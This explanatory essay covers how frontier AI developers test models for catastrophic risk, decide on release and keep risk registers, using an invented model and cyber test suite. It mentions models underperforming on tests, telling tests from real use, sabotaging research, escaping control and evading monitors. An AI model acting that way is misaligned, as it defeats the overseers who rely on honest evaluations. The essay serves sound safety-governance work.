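# Running the Same Catastrophic-Risk Tests at Every AI Model Release, and Recording the Risk That Remains

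## How tests, release decisions and risk records fit together

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. Before releasing a new model, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone cause a disaster or cause one on its own. The developer adds safeguards where the results show they are needed, decides whether to release the model and on what terms, and publishes a *system card*, a document describing the tests and safeguards for that release.

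Some risk usually remains, and weapons engineers and corporate security managers have long recorded it. Managers call the document a *risk register*, a maintained list of risks with their ratings, safeguards, owners, decisions and review dates. An AI developer can keep one too, and if it runs the same tests at each release, it can check whether an entry written for the last model still holds for the new one.

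### Which risks count as catastrophic

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

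Companies' policies cover a different set of risks from California's definition. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, surveyed twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. The companies include cyberattacks by people who use the model as a tool, which California's cyberattack clause leaves out. California's definition also leaves out automated AI research, which harms nobody directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, says the danger is speed, because systems that rapidly improve themselves could shorten the time available for dealing with every other risk. Several companies also list loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions and people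 cannot reliably correct or stop it.

The exact numbers are conventions. The British government's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites for comparison, uses "catastrophic" only for events that cause more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. The Forum's reasons for treating these risks separately matter more than the cut-off. The harm could be irreversible and come with little warning, so a developer cannot rely on learning from accidents and has to look for the dangerous abilities beforehand.

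### What the tests measure

A *capability test* measures what a model can do when testers try hard to draw out its full ability. This effort is called *elicitation*, and it can involve prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. In a cyber capability test, for example, testers might give the model a deliberately vulnerable computer system and count how often it breaks in.

A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the risk, such as training the model to refuse, screening requests and answers with a second model (a classifier), limiting access, monitoring, or securing the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model). In a *safeguard test*, testers act as attackers and try to get forbidden help from the model despite its safeguards. A *propensity test* measures what the model tends to do unasked, such as cheating at a task or misleading the people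 who supervise it.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these uses as capability assessment, and in practice the labels blur, but the results are not interchangeable. A model that refuses every request to attack a computer would score zero on a capability test run with its refusals in place, but that score would reflect its refusals, not its ability. A thief who copied the weights could train the refusals away and recover any ability they had hidden. Good results on propensity tests don't rule out misuse either, since a model with no tendency to cause trouble may still do what a malicious user tells it.

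### Risk before and after safeguards

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a non-AI example. A construction crew cuts a fibre-optic cable with no protective conduit. The data centre loses its connection and the company's financial systems go down.

The *inherent risk* is the risk before anyone takes precautions. Suppose the chance of a cut is one in ten each year and a cut costs $2 million. The NIST guide's formula multiplies the loss by its probability, which gives an exposure of $200,000 a year. The company then lays the cable in conduit, and the chance falls to one in fifty. The *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards, is now $40,000 a year, though a cut would still cost $2 million. Somebody has to decide whether to accept that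 risk, insure against it, or pay for a second cable along another route.

The idea is easier to apply to AI than the arithmetic is, because nobody has a historical rate for AI-assisted pandemics, whereas a cable company may have records of past cuts. As the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, estimates of frontier AI risk are mostly qualitative, and any numbers often come from experts' judgement. Inherent risk is also hard to measure. Quinn and colleagues mostly write of "current risk" instead, because an organisation has nearly always taken some precautions before anyone assesses it. Likewise, a model may have already learned to refuse harmful requests before it is tested. To get nearer to its inherent risk, a developer has to test a version without the safeguards, as OpenAI did when it assessed the biological knowledge of "pre-mitigation" versions of its deep research system.

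### From a threat to an entry in the register

In a hypothetical example, a developer preparing to release M-2.1, the successor to M-2.0, wants to know whether the new model makes serious cyberattacks easier.

The work begins with a *threat model*, an account of who might use the model to do harm and how. Analysts can start from a disaster and work out what an AI would have to contribute to it, or start from an ability and work out how it could be misused. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining the two approaches. For M-2.1, the threat model might be that a criminal group of modest skill uses the model to break into a water utility's control systems.

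The team then identifies the steps where the group would otherwise get stuck and writes tasks that resemble them. An *evaluation suite* is a named, versioned set of tests with its tasks, scoring rules and running instructions. This invented suite is called CY-4. The team runs it on one *model snapshot*, a single fixed set of trained weights. A product name is not enough to identify a snapshot, because a company can serve several in turn under the same name. The *tested configuration* is the snapshot plus the prompts, tools, settings and safeguards in place during the test. The team stores it in a *run record*, along with the suite version, the results and any errors.

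A test score leads to action only if the developer has decided beforehand which scores matter. An *alert threshold* is a score above which the team must look more closely. It sits below the *capability threshold*, a predefined level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Companies often express capability thresholds in words. In the version of OpenAI's policy that METR quoted in December 2025, a model reaches the "High" level for biology when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could have done with 2021 tools. No test suite measures that directly, so someone has to judge from the scores and other evidence whether the model has reached the threshold.

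If M-2.1 stays below the alert threshold on CY-4, the team files the run record. If the model crosses that threshold, the team examines it more closely, using harder tasks, stronger elicitation and outside experts. If this closer look shows that the model has reached the capability threshold, the developer adds stronger safeguards. A cautious developer also adds them when the evidence cannot rule this out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says several companies did this in 2025, releasing models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

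When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer therefore still has to decide whether to release it. The developer tests the safeguards, estimates the residual risk and brings the results to a *release gate*, a point at which release stops unless the model meets stated conditions or a named person accepts an exception. Releasing the model with a known residual risk requires a *risk acceptance*, a recorded decision to proceed by someone with the authority to make it. The register entry for M-2.1 would then describe the cyber risk, the safeguards the developer is relying on and the residual risk, and name the person responsible for that risk. It would also list events that reopen the decision, such as a published method of defeating the classifier.

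The weakest step in this process is probably the one from score to risk. A capability score describes what the model can do, but the risk also depends on how many people would try to cause harm, how far they would get without the model and what defences they would meet. A developer that copies a CY-4 score into the register as a risk rating leaves out these other factors. Ziosi and colleagues warn that test results alone cannot express risk, and they found little guidance on how to feed them into a wider risk estimate.

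### Where registers and thresholds came from

Military engineers kept hazard logs long before frontier AI models existed. The US Department of Defense has had a system-safety standard, numbered 882, since at least 1977, the date of the edition that its *MIL-STD-882B* (1984) replaced. *MIL STD 882D System Safety* (2000) required each system's residual risk to be reported to the appropriate authority, which had to accept that risk. *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) set out an eight-part process that runs from documenting the approach to managing risk over the system's life. It also required a "closed-loop" tracking system that records each hazard, the initial risk assessment, the target, the measures chosen, the evidence that they worked and the acceptance decision.

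Two details of the 2012 edition fit AI models well. The concept of event risk ties a hazard to a specified configuration of hardware and software, much as a test result applies to the configuration that was tested. Another rule is that no amount of training, warnings or protective equipment can move a hazard into the "eliminated" category, because the hazard is still present, just as a dangerous ability is still present in a model behind a classifier. According to the passage reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, if accident reports or user feedback change the estimated risk after a system enters service, the authority must accept the revised estimate.

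The risk register that managers use is a tool of enterprise risk management, the practice of handling all of an organisation's risks together. The best-known general standard for this practice, ISO 31000 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a register as a "record of information about identified risks". In 2020, NIST began publishing its IR 8286 series, which adapts the ISO 31000 process, among others, to bring cybersecurity risks to senior executives' attention. Quinn and colleagues revised the first volume in December 2025. Their model register lists an owner for every risk, who is responsible and accountable for it.

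These traditions differ in whose losses they count. Quinn and colleagues say enterprise risk management is meant to protect the organisation's own mission, finances and reputation, while the military standard covers death, injury and damage. Ziosi and colleagues follow the safety tradition for frontier AI. This matters because most victims of an AI-assisted attack would have no connection with the developer. A register that ranked risks by their cost to the company could put such an attack below an expensive lawsuit.

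Capability thresholds have a much shorter history. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, committing to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safety procedures could handle (Anthropic, *Responsible Capability Scaling*). A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gave a general description of such policies, in which a developer states what level of ability it can handle safely with its current protections and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework later that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, of which nine contained capability thresholds and seven contained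 commitments on elicitation.

These policies are appealing because their "if-then" form lets a company promise safeguards for an ability that no model yet has, without first settling when, or whether, it will appear. METR expected from the outset that voluntary promises would not be enough, and California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. But a threshold is used to decide about one model at one time, and it leaves no obvious place to record the risk that remains after the company decides to release. A risk register provides that place but cannot stop a release, so a developer that wants both functions has to combine thresholds with a register.

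### Repeating a test and measuring the right thing

If a developer announces only that a model solved 60 per cent of the tasks in a cyber suite, a reader can conclude almost nothing. The reader also needs the threshold the developer set beforehand, to judge whether the score is alarming, and the previous model's score on the same tasks, to judge whether it marks a change. Even a clear rise may be due to changes in the testing, such as better tools or ten attempts instead of one. Ziosi and colleagues report that results can swing with small differences in prompting and implementation, and that tests often give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will have. Running CY-4 on M-2.0 and M-2.1 under matching, recorded conditions removes much of this doubt. Doing so over several releases also gives the developer some idea of how soon a model will reach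 the threshold.

A test can be repeatable without being valid. It is *repeatable* if a second team, following the same instructions on the same configuration, gets the same result apart from chance variation. It is *valid* if the result reflects what the developer wanted to measure. A multiple-choice virology exam can be highly repeatable and still be a poor guide to whether a novice with the model's help could grow a virus in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A model might perform below its ability every time it is tested on CY-4, and the developer would see consistently low scores.

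Limited money and time also make it hard for tests to be both realistic and repeatable. More realistic tests tend to need many qualified people or a lot of computing power, which makes them slow and hard to repeat at every release. An automated suite is cheap to rerun but further from real conditions. Ziosi and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on how to design tests that stay both valid and reproducible as models improve.

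## Deciding which releases and updates need a full evaluation

Developers change their models and products far more often than they can repeat the slower, more realistic tests. They train a released model further, attach new tools to it, adjust the classifier that screens requests, and open the service to more customers. Most of these changes hardly affect catastrophic risk, but a few affect it a great deal, and developers have to guess which ones will before they have any test results.

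A developer can respond to a release or update in three ways. In a *full run*, it repeats the capability, safeguard and propensity tests with serious elicitation and expert review. In a *partial run*, it repeats only the tests that the change could affect, or only the automated tests that take little effort to run. With a *written justification*, it runs no tests and records why the earlier results still apply.

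OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides testing in a similar way. Every covered model goes through automated "scalable evaluations" before deployment. If the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by specialists to get harmful help from the model. OpenAI says it divides testing this way because advances in reasoning let it release improved models more often and with less training than before.

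### New models and further training

A new frontier model most needs a full evaluation because no earlier results exist for it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a "critical capability assessment" before the first external deployment of each new frontier model, and OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release. It is hard to decide which models count as new. Since product names don't reliably identify snapshots, developers should base the decision to run a full evaluation on the snapshot.

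Further training is harder to deal with because a released model may go through many small updates. Google DeepMind repeats the full assessment only if an updated version has meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance, and the company believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, it examines checkpoints (saved versions of the model) after post-training, the stage after the initial and usually largest phase of training. It considers the model's origin, size, input and output types, and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run light versions of its dangerous-capability tests.

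If a developer compares each update only with the one before, five small gains can add up to a large one without triggering a full evaluation. Google DeepMind avoids this by comparing the new version with the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment. OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but gives no baseline for measuring them. A company would also need to run some kind of test to find out whether an update meets that condition.

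General benchmarks may be a poor way to decide which updates need a full evaluation. Suppose the developer of an invented model, M-2.1, trains it further on finding flaws in software. The model's average score across mathematics, writing and general knowledge might barely change while its ability to attack computers rises sharply. Running the automated part of the invented test suite CY-4 on every updated snapshot would cost little and be more likely to catch the change.

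How often a developer needs full runs also depends on where it sets its alert threshold. Google DeepMind sets these thresholds to give warning that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose scores on a test suite rise by two points a month and the developer does a full run every six months. A model could gain twelve points between runs, so an alert threshold only five points below the score the developer considers dangerous would not give enough warning. If progress speeds up, the developer has to test more often or lower the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind says it may do either.

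Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) further separates risk assessment from the release calendar. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its covered models every three to six months. It still publishes system cards with individual releases. Between Risk Reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already publicly analysed.

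A good argument for this arrangement is that two similar models probably pose similar risks, and a team that doesn't have to rewrite the whole assessment for each can spend longer on the reasoning. But the policy doesn't quantify "significantly". Anthropic also counts system cards among its earlier public analyses, so the baseline can rise with each release, and a series of modest gains might never trigger a separate analysis. The regular Risk Report limits how long that can continue. This trigger covers chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment (a model with wide access acting against its developer's intentions) and automated research, but not cyberattack, so the developer of M-2.1 would need to add a trigger for that.

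### New tools, new products and wider access

A model can do more with better tools, even if its weights stay the same. A model that only answers questions about network security in a chat window may be able to carry out an attack once it has a command line and several hours to work. OpenAI's framework therefore covers agentic systems, which take many steps on their own, if they substantially extend what the best systems can do. This includes significant agents that only the company's staff use.

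A good earlier test may already cover such products. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say they test with scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, and Google DeepMind tries to anticipate the systems that people are likely to build. If the team tested M-2.1 with better tools than a new product offers, it would learn little from testing again. But OpenAI treats any one attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later achieve, and that bound has probably risen if the product includes tools that the original testers lacked. The developer can decide whether to retest by comparing the product's tools with those listed in the run record.

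Wider access is different because it doesn't change what the model can do. If a developer opens a service to a hundred times as many customers, a second run of CY-4 should give roughly the same score, but more people will be looking for ways past the safeguards. The developer should revise its risk estimate, and if some customers get looser safeguards than others, it should test those safeguards. Google DeepMind allows itself to skip the full assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as a release to a few trusted testers, if the responsible governance body accepts the residual risk. That reasoning no longer holds once the company opens the model to the public.

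Releasing the weights, or letting customers fine-tune the model, justifies a full evaluation even though the weights have not changed. OpenAI lists both among the changes that can make its earlier reports inapplicable. Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer rely on refusals, a classifier or monitoring, and it cannot recall the copies. OpenAI says testers' methods should match the access that users will have, which for a weight release means fine-tuning the model during the test.

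### Weakened safeguards

When a safeguard becomes weaker, the residual risk goes up even though the model is no more capable, so the earlier capability results still stand but the safeguard results are out of date. The developer may have weakened the safeguard on purpose, for instance by loosening a classifier that was blocking too many legitimate questions about biology. Or someone outside may have published a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the model's refusals.

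Developers adjust classifiers too often to bring in expert attackers each time. Under OpenAI's framework, the company chooses a way to measure how well each safeguard works and sets an "efficacy threshold" that the safeguard should reach. If the measurement is automated, a developer can repeat it after every adjustment and call in the experts when the result falls below the threshold. OpenAI also commits to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected.

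Public reports can come long after such changes. Anthropic promises either to keep to the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or to track and report noteworthy departures, generally in a later report, so outsiders might learn of a weaker safeguard months after it took effect. That delay may be acceptable for publication, but a developer that waited as long to retest would knowingly be running the service on outdated results.

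### Use inside the company

A test before public release comes too late for some dangers. A model can sabotage its developer's research or escape its test environment before any customer has seen it, and a thief can steal weights that the developer never meant to release.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. There had also been a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run while it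 strengthened its monitoring and security. An evaluation triggered only by external release would have come after all of this.

The company frameworks deal with internal use in different ways:

- Anthropic covers an internal model if it could pose risks of misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models already analysed. At a minimum, its Risk Reports include any model in use for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses such risks. The clock starts with that determination and not with the first use, so staff could be relying on the model for some time before an analysis appears.
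- Google DeepMind assesses risk at various checkpoints during development, but ties its full capability assessment to external deployment. If a model reaches one of the company's thresholds for automated research or misalignment, the company has to judge the residual risk acceptable for "high-risk internal deployment" as well as for external use. For misuse, it requires that judgement about deployment safeguards only for external use. This makes sense for attackers outside the company, though it does little about a malicious employee.
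- OpenAI can select a checkpoint during development for testing if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

OpenAI has since moved towards earlier checks. In September 2026, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's precautions among research, internal deployment and external deployment, with alignment tests at the internal deployment stage.

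The argument against an internal trigger is that training produces many checkpoints, and a full run on each would hold up research, including safety research. The tests can also be hazardous, since a cyber evaluation gives a capable model both tools and a reason to attack something. In August, OpenAI required its strictest security for work involving Astra, and many jobs remained paused until staff could move them to safer environments. A workable compromise is to screen checkpoints automatically during training and require a full run before staff give a model wide access or let it work autonomously on a large scale. The developer then has the results before internal exposure is greatest.

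### The calendar and the law

A model can become more dangerous even if its developer doesn't change it, because users find better prompts, programmers build better scaffolding, and jailbreaks spread. Reviewing the model on a fixed date catches changes that nobody thought to report. METR found that nine of the twelve company policies it surveyed address how often the company will evaluate its models.

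Fixed evaluation dates have a weakness, because repeating the same test on the same model snapshot will mostly reproduce the old score. The team needs newer elicitation methods to learn anything. When the date arrives, it should therefore first check whether those methods or the threats have changed. If neither has, a written justification for skipping the full evaluation is enough.

European and Californian rules also influence the timing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and, for models covered by the EU AI Act, with the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI records its assessment of each covered model in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which corresponds to the "transparency report" in the Californian law. For models under the EU Act, it will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to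 believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the risk. Its examples include further post-training that changes the model's abilities, new uses or integrations that raise the risk, and a serious incident.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
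- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under an appendix to the EU Code.

These exemptions save work, but each could let a change go unnoticed. A developer might decide that capabilities are unchanged because the weights are the same, even though users have learned to get more out of the model. A planned release may be delayed, and the older model may stay in service after the new one arrives. A developer that relies on the one-month exemption should give it an expiry date, so that the review still happens if the new model is late. Updating a report is also different from running tests. OpenAI provides separately for "light touch" evaluations, which it may run when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have changed.

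The company rules also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions published since May 2024, and OpenAI said in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. A developer that skips a full evaluation should therefore record which version of its rules allowed it to. Otherwise a later reviewer may judge the decision by rules that did not exist when it was made.

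### Relying on a stronger model's results

Developers often release a smaller or cheaper model after a stronger one. If the stronger model could not give serious help with a biological weapon, the smaller one presumably cannot either, and the developer can skip the full evaluation. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 rely on a stronger model's earlier assessment in this way.

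The frameworks allow this reasoning. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, as long as it justifies the grouping. OpenAI says that if a model is below its "High" threshold, models it derives from that model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This applies to models made by fine-tuning, distillation (training one model to imitate another) or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely).

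A developer can rely on a stronger model's test results only if the new model is weaker at the specific capability being tested. A small model trained heavily on code could do worse than its larger relative on most benchmarks and still be better at breaking into computers. Before relying on the stronger model's cyber results, the developer should run at least the automated cyber tests on both models, with the same tools and number of attempts. The stronger model's assessment must also be recent enough to reflect current elicitation methods. If the developer later releases a third model, it should compare that model with the one that had the full evaluation, because comparing it with the intermediate model would let small errors accumulate.

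Safeguards complicate the argument. Suppose the stronger model had the dangerous ability and the developer released it because a classifier and trained refusals kept the risk low. The smaller model may have the ability too, and its refusals come from its own training, so they may fail against attacks that the stronger model resisted. The developer can reuse the classifier, but it still has to check that the classifier is switched on in the new product and catches the new model's harmful answers. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards or stress tests. That is plausible for a shared classifier but much less so for refusals, because each model learns them separately.

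Tendencies are a further problem because they don't necessarily change with ability. A weaker model may cheat or mislead its supervisors more often than a stronger one simply because its training rewarded different behaviour. Lower ability limits the damage such a model can do, but doesn't show that it is well behaved. Anthropic's trigger for internal models is greater risk, which can come from worse tendencies. For public models, the trigger is greater capability, so a less capable model with worse tendencies would not trigger a separate analysis. Propensity tests on each new snapshot would fill this gap, and the automated ones take relatively few resources.

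More cautiously, the developer can assume that the smaller model has every dangerous ability found in the larger one and apply the same safeguards without repeating the capability tests. If the assumption is wrong, users face some unnecessary inconvenience. But the safeguard tests become more important, because the developer is no longer relying on the model to lack any dangerous ability.

### Matching the test to the change

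The defaults below follow from these arguments. Some are stricter than the companies' own rules, particularly on internal use. Where two rows apply, the developer should use the stricter one.

| Type of change | Default response | When to do more or less |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier model | Full run before release | A limited trial with trusted testers may come first, if a named person accepts the risk |
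| Further training of a released model | Partial run: automated capability tests, refusals and propensities | Full run if dangerous abilities have risen materially since the last full run |
| Smaller model that relies on a stronger one's results | Partial run: automated capability comparison, safeguards and propensities | Full run if the smaller model does better on any dangerous-capability suite |
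| New tool or agent product | Partial run with the new tools | Written justification if the earlier test used equal or better tools and the safeguards are unchanged |
| Weakened or bypassed safeguard | Partial run: safeguard tests only | Expert attackers if the safeguard falls below its required standard |
| More users, same safeguards | Written justification with a revised risk estimate | Partial run if some users get looser safeguards |
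| Release of weights or customer fine-tuning | Full run, with fine-tuning by the testers | No lighter option for a frontier model |
| Large-scale or autonomous internal use | Full run before the use begins | Partial run for checkpoints with restricted access |
| Six months since the last review | Written justification | Partial run if elicitation methods or threats have changed; full run if the partial run reaches an alert threshold |

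## Choosing the tests and fixing them in advance

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. A developer that picks those tests after seeing the new model can unintentionally pick ones that make it look safe. It is better to derive the tests from the threat model and fix them before the run.

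### From a threat to a list of tests

In the invented M-2.1 example, the threat is a criminal group breaking into a water utility's control systems. If the group fails at a step it cannot avoid, the whole attack fails. The team asks people who defend utilities to list the steps and say where a group like this would get stuck today. Their answers, also invented, might look like this:

| Step | Can the group do it without M-2.1? | Test in CY-4 | What a high score would change |
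|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the office network | Usually, with stolen passwords bought online | None | Nothing |
| Cross from the office network to the control network | Rarely | Reach a marked machine in a practice network | Outside specialists examine the model; the classifier covers more requests of this kind |
| Work out how to operate the pumps and valves | Rarely | Change a setting in a simulated plant without causing a shutdown | Only vetted customers get help with industrial equipment |
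| Stay unnoticed long enough to finish | Sometimes | Repeat the practice attack with detection software running | The risk estimate assumes that fewer victims stop the attack in time |

The second column determines which tests to include. M-2.1 may write excellent emails that trick staff into revealing their passwords, but testing that skill would reveal little about this threat because the group can already buy passwords. The last column is a check on the suite. A test doesn't belong in the fixed suite if neither a high nor a low score would change a safeguard, a release condition or a risk estimate.

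The developer should score each step separately. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes traditional benchmarks as fixed test sets that researchers reuse to keep results comparable, with a single score for ranking models. An average is a poor measure of danger when the steps form a chain, because a model that does very well on two steps and very badly on the third may be less dangerous than one that does fairly well on all three.

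The form of the test also has to suit the step. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations prompted models as a chatbot user would. Crossing from one network to another can take hours of trying commands and recovering from failures, so CY-4 has to give the model tools and time. Some outside testers already test separate parts of an attack. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of that non-profit's grading of AI companies, lists the firm Pattern Labs as testing evasion, simulated network attacks, and the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities.

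The same method works for a model that misbehaves on its own. To sabotage its developer's research, a model would need a tendency to do so, the ability to do it covertly, access to something important, and monitors that failed to catch it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, several of which match these conditions. Capability tests are needed to check the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Propensity tests provide evidence on whether Anthropic is right that it is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment. Other claims concern how far precautions would limit the harm, so the developer has to test its monitoring as well. Anthropic also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. Tests derived from the threat model cannot check that claim, which is a good reason to have outsiders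 look for threats the team missed.

### What each type of assessment can support

Test scores need an argument to connect them to a conclusion about risk. The Frontier Model Forum's April 2025 report *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common types of assessment, each with its own argument.

A *relative capability assessment* compares the new model with one that the developer has already assessed. For example, a developer might use a stronger model's results to assess a smaller one. The comparison can support release if the new model is clearly weaker than a model that was safe without safeguards, or about as capable as a model that was safe with safeguards the new one will share. It offers much less reassurance about a model that is more capable than all its predecessors. The Forum accepts a modest gain when the model is far from any threshold, since even a large measurement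 error would not bring it close. Near a threshold, a small gain on a benchmark could reflect a meaningful gain in dangerous ability. A new ability, such as operating a computer, may need its own assessment even if the model's general scores are lower than its predecessor's.

A *bottleneck assessment* tests whether a model can help with the steps that currently stop attackers, as CY-4 does. If the model cannot help with a step that attackers must complete, the developer can argue that the risk is low even without safeguards. Passing every test does not prove that the model is dangerous, but the developer can no longer make this argument and needs either stronger safeguards or further evidence.

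The argument also fails if the experts chose the wrong bottleneck. In the Forum's example, a model that performs badly at devising new biological threats might still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. Attackers might also combine two models with complementary strengths, or get past the bottleneck later with better tools.

In a *threat simulation assessment*, participants act out a large part of the scenario from beginning to end. In a biological version, novices attempt harmless substitutes for the main laboratory steps. One group has the model, and a control group has only ordinary resources. The difference in their success is the *uplift* from the model. The result doesn't depend on anyone having identified the right bottleneck, and analysts can combine it with estimates of how many people would attempt an attack. But the organisers supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal,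 which a real attacker would have to find. A trial with too few participants can also miss a real effect.

For cyberattacks, the model itself can act as the attacker in an isolated test environment. This simulation needs no human participants, so a developer can repeat it far more easily than a laboratory trial.

The Forum suggests a rough order in which a developer starts with a relative assessment, examines bottlenecks if the comparison is inconclusive, and uses a simulation if no bottleneck remains. In practice, teams often run several of these at once, which makes sense when a release date is close and some of the work is slow.

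### Which tests to run at every release

Automated tests, *expert red-teaming* (specialists trying to get dangerous help from the model) and *human uplift trials* (the controlled experiments with novices) need different schedules because they differ in cost and speed. The Forum says that relative assessments, which mostly use automated benchmarks, take days. Bottleneck assessments of models near a threshold take a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if early results are worrying. The last column of this table is a proposal.

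| Method | Main cost | Speed | Repeatability | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Computing, and building the tasks | Hours to days | High, under matching settings | Every full run, and the relevant parts in a partial run |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' time | Days to weeks | Moderate, because experts differ and learn from earlier rounds | Every full run, for a fixed number of days on the limiting steps; longer after an alert |
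| Human uplift trial | Participants, supervision and often a laboratory | Slowest of the three | Low, because each trial needs new participants | Periodically, and when a new kind of ability appears |

The Frontier Model Forum also prefers to run uplift studies periodically, because they take many resources and may not reveal much about each model. Results from different times are also hard to compare, because the control group uses whatever ordinary resources are available at the time. If those improve, the measured uplift can fall even though novices with the new model do better than before. A developer that compares trials from different years should therefore report both groups' results as well as the difference between them.

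An occasional laboratory trial can help a developer set thresholds on the cheaper tests. If novices succeed in the laboratory only with models that score above a certain level on an automated test, that level is some evidence for where the threshold should be. But the developer will have few such data points, and later models may reach the same score with a different mix of skills.

### Setting the alert threshold

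To set an alert threshold, the team first has to choose the score at which it could no longer argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum describes using expert performance to choose that score. If a novice using the model does far worse than experts on a key task, that task is probably still a bottleneck. This reasoning assumes that the model's help isn't dangerous enough to matter if it leaves novices below expert level, which may be false if many more people get that help.

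The alert threshold then must be lower, and the margin must cover more than the progress expected between full runs. Suppose virologists average 60 per cent on a test of solving laboratory problems, and the developer treats that as the worrying score. It expects new models to gain eight points before the next full run. It allows six more for better prompts and tools that users may discover after release, and four for statistical uncertainty. Subtracting all three from 60 gives an alert threshold of 42 per cent.

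Adding the allowances together is cautious, since the worst cases may not coincide. It also causes more false alarms, each of which might take a couple of weeks of expert work. That is usually less harmful than missing a dangerous ability, but if every new model sets off the alert, staff may start to treat it as a formality. In that case, the developer should improve its evidence about the worrying score before raising the threshold.

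In an early public example from 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical capability level above it. The company thought a later version might reach that level within months and sped up its work on safeguards.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) used a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. It found that no model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed the one for persuasion and manipulation.

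Anthropic had earlier used the same colours differently. Its yellow-line test was an easier version of the red-line test, so a model that failed the easy version would also fail the hard one. For instance, a test of whether a model could spread and sustain itself might omit the step of registering a misspelt copy of the company's web address, because there are only so many good misspellings. This gives a margin without anyone having to guess how many points it should be. It works only if everything in the easier version is also in the harder one.

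Anthropic's first policy also called for a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the danger level, measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in training efficiency. Anthropic dropped the fixed figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations could not support a precise buffer.

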